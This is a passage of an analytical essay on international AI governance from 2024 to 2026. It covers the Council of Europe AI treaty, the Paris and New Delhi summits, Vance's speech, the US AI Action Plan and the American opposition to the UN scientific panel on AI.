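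Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's coverage of public and private actors reflects its origin in a human rights organisation. Human rights law is traditionally about what states owe people, which makes it easier to write duties for a public hospital than for a software company.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The United States made no declaration when it signed, so it would have to make one on ratification.

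### One hospital system under each option

Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest scans and decide which patients a specialist should see first. The software misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in others, and the government accepts that this significantly affects human rights. The system is the same in every column below.

| | Public hospital | Private hospital, if the state applies the treaty's duties to companies | Private hospital, if the state chooses other measures |
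|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal accuracy | The state must have measures to find, document and reduce the risk | The same | The state must address the risk but can choose how, perhaps through product licensing or a voluntary code |
| Testing before first use | Required where appropriate | The same | Only if the state chooses to require it |
| A patient's complaint | Enough information to contest the decision, and an authority to hear the complaint | The same | Whatever the state's other laws and measures provide |
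| Oversight and reporting | An independent body oversees compliance, and the state reports to the conference | The same | The same, but for the measures the state has chosen |

A private firm that runs the software under contract for a public hospital belongs in the first column, because it acts on the hospital's behalf. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI would probably not apply to the scan reader in any of the cases, since patients do not interact with it. It could apply to a chatbot that books their appointments. The research exception applies if the developer is still testing the software on old scans, with no effect on patients.

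In the United States, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would be in the first column, while a military hospital might fall under the defence exception. A county hospital is more complicated because of the treaty's federal clause, the only reservation the treaty allows. The clause lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. If the United States used it, the treaty would still bind the federal government. On matters that only the states could regulate, the federal government would have to inform them of the treaty, recommend it and encourage them to act.

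For a private American hospital, the government could cite the Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews many diagnostic programs as medical devices. The choice between the two options might therefore make little practical difference in medicine. It would matter more for products with few federal rules, such as companion chatbots.

### Ratifications and the status of the US signature

The treaty enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Only the EU has ratified it so far. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June.

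On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's table of signatures and ratifications, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only the EU's ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. The EU's counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty needs four more, at least three of them from member states.

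No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, those three ratifications must come from the 15 other member states that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The fourth could come from any signatory, including the United States. There is also a waiting period, so if four signatories ratified on 15 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

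The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Trump administration publicly rejected global governance of AI in Paris in February 2025, so ratification is unlikely while Trump is in office. A later president who wanted to join would first have to choose between a Senate vote and an executive agreement, because the treaty allows "ratification, acceptance or approval". An executive agreement would be easier to defend if existing American law already covered most of the treaty's duties.

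For now, the United States has only a signatory's general duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The text is so flexible that it is hard to say what would breach that duty. Failing to pass an AI law or create an oversight body would not breach it, because only parties have to take those steps. Revoking Biden's executive order almost certainly did not either. A deliberate policy of using AI to deny people their rights might, but it would probably also violate human rights treaties that the United States has ratified.

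The United States could end even this limited duty by sending a formal notice, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. If it ratified the Council of Europe treaty, it could still leave on about three months' notice.

### Is the treaty too weak to matter?

There is a good case that the treaty is weak. A party can often satisfy it with existing law, decide for itself which systems are significant and use voluntary measures for companies. No outside body can order a party to do more. The treaty exempts defence, much security work and most models still in development, where some of the gravest risks may arise. It was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

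Its supporters reply that some common rules are better than none. In a Council of Europe brochure, Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general, warns that without agreed rules AI will end up with "those who answer to no one". The legal affairs committee of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly also supported law over voluntary promises. Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee welcomed the final draft and believed legal regulation was necessary to avoid or reduce the risks.

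The treaty does have features that the Bletchley and Seoul declarations lack. A party must create a route for complaints, give an independent body the power to oversee compliance, and explain to other governments how it deals with companies. A party cannot exempt its federal agencies by reservation. Because the treaty is a framework, the parties can add more specific agreements later, and one of those could in principle cover frontier models. Amending the treaty itself would be difficult because every party has to accept the change.

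The treaty could fairly be called a "legal floor" for its parties, but the floor would be low, and the treaty is not yet in force. It would also leave a large gap, because China could join only after the treaty enters into force and only with the parties' unanimous consent. The treaty therefore offers no early route to common rules for the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers.

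US ratification could better protect people subject to federal agency decisions, especially where they now have no clear way to contest an automated decision. It would do little to control frontier models unless the government chose to go beyond the treaty's requirements. A seat in the Conference of the Parties might be more valuable to the United States than the current text, because members will discuss which measures are "appropriate" for companies, many of them American.

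## The change of policy in 2025 and the refusal to sign in Paris

On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the cancellations as a whole with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and gave no reason specific to AI until three days later.

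### What the revocation ended and what it left standing

The revocation ended the developers' reporting duty and the State Department's diplomatic tasks under Biden's order. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel guidance that agencies have already issued or agreements they have already signed under it, so Trump told the directors of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to undo or amend it where appropriate. He also ordered a review of Biden's national security memoranda, including one on AI from October 2024, which he left in force for the time being.

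On 23 January, Trump ordered a second review, for AI alone, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to identify actions under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed.

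Anything the advisers did not object to could stay. The US AI Safety Institute stayed open, and another Biden order, on AI infrastructure, remained in force for six months. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Trump later described the revocation in stronger terms. In a December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that under Executive Order 14179 he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". This is slightly inaccurate, because his first-day order revoked Biden's, as he told Congress in a March 2025 letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). "Paralyze" is also a strong word for Biden's order, which required reports from frontier developers but did not stop them from releasing models.

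Executive Order 14179 contained nothing to replace Section 11 of Biden's order, which gave instructions on diplomacy. Trump asked for an action plan within 180 days, so until July 2025 the government had a declared aim but no published strategy for pursuing it abroad. The Paris summit took place less than three weeks into that period.

### The Paris statement

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments signed a closing text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which was limited to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. The statement was a political commitment, and EU governments had approved it on 6 February as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

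The signatories had six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

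The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the statement has none. When a draft leaked before the summit, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI safety, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", as quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*.

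The Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61 and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, possibly because some governments joined late. China, India, Brazil and Japan all signed.

The United States and the United Kingdom stood out as the only founding members of the Network of safety institutes that did not sign. Their institutes had tested Claude and o1 together a few months earlier. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and others were also missing from the list of signatories, including Saudi Arabia, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration.

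### Why the United States declined

The United States did not immediately explain its decision, Reuters reported, and the Law Gazette wrote that it had declined to give its reasons. The available explanations are therefore second-hand. An official from a signatory country who had attended the talks on the text said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a press report preserved by Unique Tokens. CSIS reported the same objection and said the Americans also objected to the references to inclusivity and diversity. A source close to the organisers told reporters that the refusal was expected because Washington resisted strict regulation, PYMNTS wrote.

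The objections to multilateralism and diversity are more convincing than the objection to regulation, since the statement regulated nothing. Its signatories called for a global reflection on subjects including gender equality and linguistic diversity, three weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to end diversity programmes. They also made coordination in "international governance" a priority and endorsed two new UN projects. When Transformer published the draft, it doubted that the administration would sign. A commentary in Worldcrunch concluded that the dispute was over worldview rather than language. The two are hard to separate, because the statement required little of its signatories except agreement on values.

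### Why the United Kingdom declined

A British government spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Americans, by contrast, reportedly disliked the emphasis on governance itself. The prime minister's office said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following Washington. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

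Some observers doubted this account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought the refusal reflected strategic alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". A person close to the government had also suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about vagueness.

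In July 2025 the minister Baroness Twycross repeated Britain's official reason for not signing in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI within "a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025). The Trump administration did not share that aim. The two refusals probably had some causes in common, including the British government's wish to avoid a quarrel with Trump, but they are poor evidence of a shared policy.

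### Vice President Vance's argument

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the summit for about 15 minutes on 11 February. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, regulation would favour growth, AI would be free of ideological bias, and workers would benefit. His argument against restrictive rules, which he made across these points, has four premises.

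Vance began by claiming that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He argued that America's open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest, and that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised this part of the speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", in which developers do not need approval in advance. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, shared the concern about excessive regulation but accepted new AI rules if they were based on risk and relied mainly on existing laws.

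President Emmanuel Macron of France disagreed, saying at the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Raimondo and Kelly had made a similar case for the US institute, based on public trust. But DW reported that Macron also called for less red tape, so he and Vance disagreed partly about how much regulation was needed. Hardly anyone defends excessive regulation, and Vance did not say how to tell an excessive rule from a useful one. American investment alone is also weak evidence about the effects of regulation, because the country has other advantages, such as chips and algorithms, which Vance listed in the same speech.

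Vance also argued that companies with an established advantage are very often the ones that ask for safety rules, and that governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more customers than a start-up can. Leading developers had asked Congress to put the US institute into law, and Amodei, who runs one of them, had called for mandatory testing.

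But companies were not the only ones asking for regulation. Miotti, whose group is a campaign organisation, complained that the Paris draft did too little about risk. Rules can also exempt small firms. Biden's reporting duty applied to developers of the most powerful models, most of whom were the incumbents Vance had in mind. And a company can have a selfish reason to point out a real danger, so its self-interest justifies scrutinising a proposed rule but doesn't show that the rule is bad.

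Vance's third premise was that foreign rules already burden American firms. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers privacy. He said that smaller firms faced endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines under the GDPR, and that some had blocked European users. He was troubled by reports that governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept that".

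The two laws Vance criticised do impose a real burden, but they apply to European companies too, and any government may set conditions for doing business in its own market. Neither law is an AI safety rule or an international agreement. The Digital Services Act is strictest on the largest platforms, so in criticising it Vance was defending incumbents, which he had warned against elsewhere in the speech. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that Europe's approach to AI would emphasise innovation, collaboration and open-source technology. Her remarks countered the charge that Europe only regulates, but did not address the costs Vance described.

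Vance then said that the United States wanted to be the "partner of choice" for other countries, and warned them against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian states. He compared it with surveillance cameras and 5G telephone equipment, and said that such deals would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but the reference was clear. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and the share price of Nvidia, the American chip maker, had fallen by 17 per cent.

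China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, replied diplomatically that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, PYMNTS reported. A government can also reject the choice Vance offered. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion in investment at the time of the summit, and the Paris signatories supported open models, which anyone can run on their own computers. Running a model this way removes some of the danger because the data need not go to the developer, though the model may still contain censorship or hidden weaknesses. Depending on an American supplier also carries political risks, and Vance's warning about what America would not accept gave his audience some reason to think so.

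If all four premises hold, they support lighter regulation and purchases from American companies, but they do not show that frontier models are safe or that governments can deal with the risks separately. Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also promised to keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", so he accepted that some capabilities are dangerous. He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, which leaves room for some kind of international rules.

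### The international part of America's AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy Trump had ordered in January. Fox News (2025) reported that he was expected to sign executive orders on AI the same day. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, in three parts covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It creates no commitments to other states.

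The international part begins with exports. The White House wanted to offer allies and partners the whole American "AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, because countries that could not buy it would turn to rivals. The Commerce Department was to put Vance's appeal to choose American technology into practice by collecting proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages, and other agencies would help arrange the deals.

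The next recommendation, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", deals most directly with international rules. It named the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and two bodies that deal with telecommunications and internet addresses. The White House supported cooperation among "likeminded nations", but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'" that advanced "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

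The list includes the OECD and the G7, even though the first Trump administration had joined the OECD's AI Principles in 2019. China belongs to neither body, so Chinese influence cannot explain every complaint. The complaint about vagueness had some merit, and CSIS had also criticised the G7's code of conduct as vague. But CSIS wanted more detailed guidance on risk, whereas the White House wanted governance that would "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In July 2025, its policy was to remain in the existing bodies and have the State and Commerce Departments argue for this approach there.

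The White House was much more willing to accept rules on export controls. It recommended closer enforcement of the limits on advanced AI chips, including a study of location-tracking features for the chips, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It wanted allies to adopt matching controls and not to sell what American companies could not. If allies sold those goods anyway, Washington could use tariffs, or a rule that extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The plan favoured agreements among smaller groups of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

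Through its chip controls, the administration demands that foreign companies follow American rules and backs the demand with threats, although it objected to European rules for American companies. It can answer that chip controls protect national security, while the EU's laws concern content and privacy. The distinction is serious, but a European government that regards frontier models as a security risk could use the same argument for its own rules.

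The White House also wanted the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It gave this work to the US institute, which had become CAISI in June. CAISI was to test American models with their developers and examine models from adversary countries, including for backdoors. On biological risks, the White House went beyond voluntary measures and wanted an enforced requirement that research institutions with federal funding buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

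### What changed and what did not

The purpose of international work on AI changed most. Biden had asked his diplomats for a framework to manage AI's risks and gain its benefits. Trump asked for dominance, and his officials judged international bodies largely by whether they helped or hindered it. Officials replaced the word "safety" with "opportunity", "innovation" and "national security". The new wording also affected the work, because testing whether AI can help someone build nuclear weapons fits easily under national security, but testing for discrimination does not.

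The United States also became less willing to sign summit texts, though its refusal in Paris is imperfect evidence of this because the texts differed. The declarations it had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul dealt mainly with frontier risks, while the Paris statement was much broader and contained more about inclusion and sustainability than about dangerous models. The new administration might have more readily accepted a narrow text on a subject such as biological weapons, at least without the references to the United Nations.

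Neither administration wanted binding rules for frontier models. Even the treaty that Biden's officials signed has none, and the Action Plan proposed no treaty on AI safety. Under both administrations, the government tested models for cyber and weapons risks with the developers' consent. Commercial motives had also played a part before 2025, in the launch of the Network.

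## The United Nations panel and the New Delhi summit, August 2025 to July 2026

The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 called for staying in international bodies and arguing there against burdensome rules. A month later, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, one of them a scientific panel. The United States allowed their creation without a vote, but in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. By then US officials were treating the panel as an attempt to regulate AI. Its members and supporters replied that it could only inform governments.

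### Two bodies that cannot make rules

A UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024, when Biden was still president. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the panel was to resemble existing bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. UN members committed to both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, which the UN General Assembly set out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

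The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter briefs on single subjects. Unlike an AI safety institute, the panel does not test models.

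The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not apply, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

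The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and others. It alternates between Geneva and New York. Participants hear the panel's report and discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, open models and help for poorer countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the meeting, and participants do not negotiate a joint text.

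The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations, and it gave neither body any power over states or companies. It also excluded military AI from the work of both bodies. It provided no new budget, so the UN must support them from existing resources and voluntary donations.

### From silence to rejection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, though any member could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the American delegate asked for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes no American statement on the AI resolution. The United States apparently passed up an easy opportunity to record an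 objection, though that does not mean it supported the resolution.

The administration made its first clear objection four weeks later, at a Security Council debate on AI and international peace that South Korea convened on 24 September. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Guterres called the panel and the Dialogue "practical tools to make AI safer, more inclusive and more accountable" and urged governments to build "coherent global regulatory frameworks". Bengio, an invited expert, told the Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions. He wanted more research on ways to verify agreements about AI, because countries might not trust each other to keep them.

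Kratsios, the head of OSTP, spoke for the United States. He said his government "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also dismissed as ideological the concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the US tone had changed. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, described the speech as a respectful but firm message that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

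The Dialogue held its launch meeting in New York the next day. The State Department's position that week was milder than Kratsios's. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quoted a spokesperson saying the United States would "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values. This repeated the wording of the Action Plan. The spokesperson's statement is compatible with Kratsios's if "global governance" means an international body with authority and "governance approaches" means whatever policies governments choose to share.

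Later in 2025, the United States told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". It argued that AI governance had to respect national sovereignty, but said it was still ready to "engage with countries to foster innovation". Axios (2025) pointed out that if an AI disaster happened, this position might leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

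### Trump's plan to verify the ban on biological weapons

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He said that AI "could be one of the great things ever, but it also can be dangerous", and that he hoped the UN would "play a constructive role".

The convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties, including the United States, to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no inspectors and no standing system to check compliance. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add one, until the George W. Bush administration rejected their draft in 2001. Trump was therefore offering to help address a lack of compliance checks that an earlier Republican administration had left in place.

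Read literally, Trump's proposal does not conflict with the rejection of global governance. It would use AI to inspect laboratories and biological weapons programmes, which a binding treaty already covers, whereas Kratsios objected to international control over AI itself.

The reasons behind the two positions are harder to reconcile. Suppose the system compares satellite images, equipment purchases and scientific papers, and flags a vaccine factory as a possible weapons site. The country that owns the factory will want to know who built the model, what data it was trained on, how often it raises false alarms and who can overrule it. Few rivals will trust the result if Washington alone answers those questions, but answering them jointly would require the parties to agree on international standards for testing and overseeing at least one AI system. That country could also object on grounds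 of sovereignty, as the United States did over AI.

The proposal shows that the administration does not oppose all international oversight, since it was prepared to accept some for biological weapons, which nearly all states have renounced. Supporters of AI rules could reply that a frontier model able to help someone make such a weapon should be treated similarly, and the Action Plan treated that ability as a national security risk. The administration's best answer is probably that AI, unlike biological weapons, has many legitimate uses.

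Trump announced an aim but did not present a draft agreement or explain how the system would work. The United States would need other parties' agreement, and probably their data, to give the system a formal role under the convention.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

When the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2 in favour, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

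The American representative explained her government's "strong objection to the establishment of the [Panel] as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

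Much of this was an objection to the creation of the panel, which the General Assembly had established in August without American opposition. The February vote decided only who would sit on it. The phrase "as currently constituted" suggests that the United States might have accepted a different panel, but the representative did not describe one in the reported remarks.

American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine joined it too, although it had abstained from the vote over one member, an expert nominated by Russia who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom supported the panel but wanted its members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.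 A state could make these criticisms of how the panel might work without rejecting the UN's role.

The vote put the American objection on record but did not stop the appointments, as no state has a veto in the General Assembly. That record has some value for a government that worries UN texts will gradually become expectations or law.

### New Delhi

Eight days later Kratsios led the US delegation at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). His wording was broader than in September, when he had rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert" control and governance.

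At a session on American AI exports, Kratsios used a different idea of sovereignty from the one the United States had used at the UN. He said a country was truly sovereign in AI if it was "owning and using best-in-class technology" for its people's benefit, The Telegraph India reported. He argued that no country could realistically build everything itself, and that waiting to try would only delay the benefits. He also noted that Trump had repealed Biden's "diffusion framework", which limited AI exports and had put India in a second tier of partners.

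That last point was fair, since Biden's officials had also controlled other countries' access to AI. But ownership gives a country less independence if it cannot replace its supplier. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, later described developing countries' concern as dependence on systems "you did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". Guterres told the summit that a few countries could not decide AI's future for everyone, and that it should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires".

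Kratsios also accused international forums of creating an atmosphere of fear and dwelling too much on risks, according to SITA, a Slovak news agency. He warned that regulation in the name of safety could centralise power and even lead to tyrannical control. He said the change in the summit's name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" was a sign that the discussion was moving in the right direction.

Only the Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its title, yet it produced the most detailed text on dangerous models, so a summit's title doesn't reliably show what it does about safety.

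The warning about tyranny is more serious, because a body that could decide who may train powerful models would have enormous power, and a government or company might capture it. Yet the same danger exists without regulation. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio had listed the concentration of power among the main risks, because very capable models could give a few companies or countries a decisive advantage. The disagreement is over whether regulation or its absence is more likely to concentrate power, and an advisory panel adds little to either risk.

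Kratsios spoke before the leaders' statement was released. An American endorsement would not have contradicted his speech, because a summit declaration creates no authority over anyone. In Paris the Americans had reportedly objected to language about multilateralism and diversity, so they probably care more about the wording of such a statement than about its being international.

### The International AI Safety Report

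Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 independent experts contribute to it, with a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Its secretariat is in the United Kingdom. The report deals only with the safety of advanced AI, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as farming, education and languages. Ressa said the panel had relied on the report as a source.

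Some of the American arguments against the panel apply to this report better than others. The charge that the UN has exceeded its mandate hardly applies, because the project began at a British summit and has its staff in Britain. The complaint about fear applies more to this report than to the panel, because the report is entirely about risk. Both this report and the panel's reports give governments evidence and leave the policy to them, so there is little basis in either case for the fear of centralised control. A government could reasonably support one and oppose the other, but it would need a reason beyond the fact that both are international.

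### Does the panel only inform?

The panel's chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), includes speakers from China, Russia, the United Kingdom and about thirty other delegations, but none from the United States.

Several delegations asked whether the panel would make recommendations. Bengio said it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it hard to stick to the evidence. Governments could bring their own values and choices to the Dialogue, he said. The European Union's delegate agreed that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy". India also wanted the panel's members to keep strictly to their mandate.

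The American charge that the UN was trying to "regulate" AI is wrong about the panel's present powers. The objection is more defensible as a concern about where the process may lead. Many governments at the briefing wanted more than information. Together with China, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" and asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations". Costa Rica, which had helped negotiate the resolution, described the two bodies as a beginning. The UN's advisers partly modelled the AI panel on the climate panel, which published its first report in 1990. Governments adopted the climate convention two years later.

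But the climate precedent also shows that the danger is limited. The convention bound the United States only because the Senate and the president consented, and Trump could still leave. An AI treaty would need American consent too. The United States cannot, however, stop the panel from influencing other governments, which may cite it when they write their own laws. American companies that sell in those countries will have to follow those laws. Vance had complained in Paris about this kind of foreign rule.

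Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, partly supported the complaint about bureaucracy, telling the meeting that everyone knew "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be". But the panel worked fast by UN standards. Its members formed seven working groups, met two or three times a week and finished a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment. Bengio conceded that strong evidence of AI's effects will always arrive after companies have released the technology, because studies take months or years. Governments must therefore sometimes act without strong evidence, and may guard against a risk that never materialises or ignore a real one.

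The Americans were not alone in worrying about too much emphasis on risk. India's delegate said that risks should not become the panel's sole focus, and South Korea's wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". Ressa's language gave critics something to quote. She called the evidence "alarming enough" and said that what the members had agreed on was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She meant that 40 people had to settle on claims nearly all of them could accept. (Members could record a dissent in the report, but none did.)

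Alarm is a fault only if the evidence does not justify it. Bengio said, as one example, that the most advanced systems now let non-experts launch cyberattacks. The Trump administration takes this danger seriously in its domestic policy, and its institute tests models for it. On this risk, the administration disagrees with the panel more about who should assess the danger than about whether it is real.

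### Geneva

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The General Assembly had decided to hold the first annual Dialogue in Geneva, alongside an International Telecommunication Union summit. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, planned it for 6 and 7 July.

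The United States risked little in Geneva, because the meeting's only formal product was to be a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Staying silent in this process carried slightly more risk. China used the June briefing to support a leading role for the UN, ask for practical recommendations and warn against an "AI Iron curtain". An American delegate could have pressed for more attention to AI's benefits, as India's did. That would have been closer to the Action Plan, which recommended countering Chinese influence by arguing inside international bodies.

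US opposition could still weaken the panel in practice. Its members work from existing research, and American companies and, to a lesser extent, the American institute hold much of the information they would need about frontier models. Neither is obliged to share it with the panel. Bengio also asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, and the panel, which depends on donations, would be harder to fund without a large donor like the United States.

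The next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their current terms. The United States can demand another recorded vote then, but it would need far more support than it had in February 2026 to change the outcome.

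## International rules on military AI, 2014 to 2026

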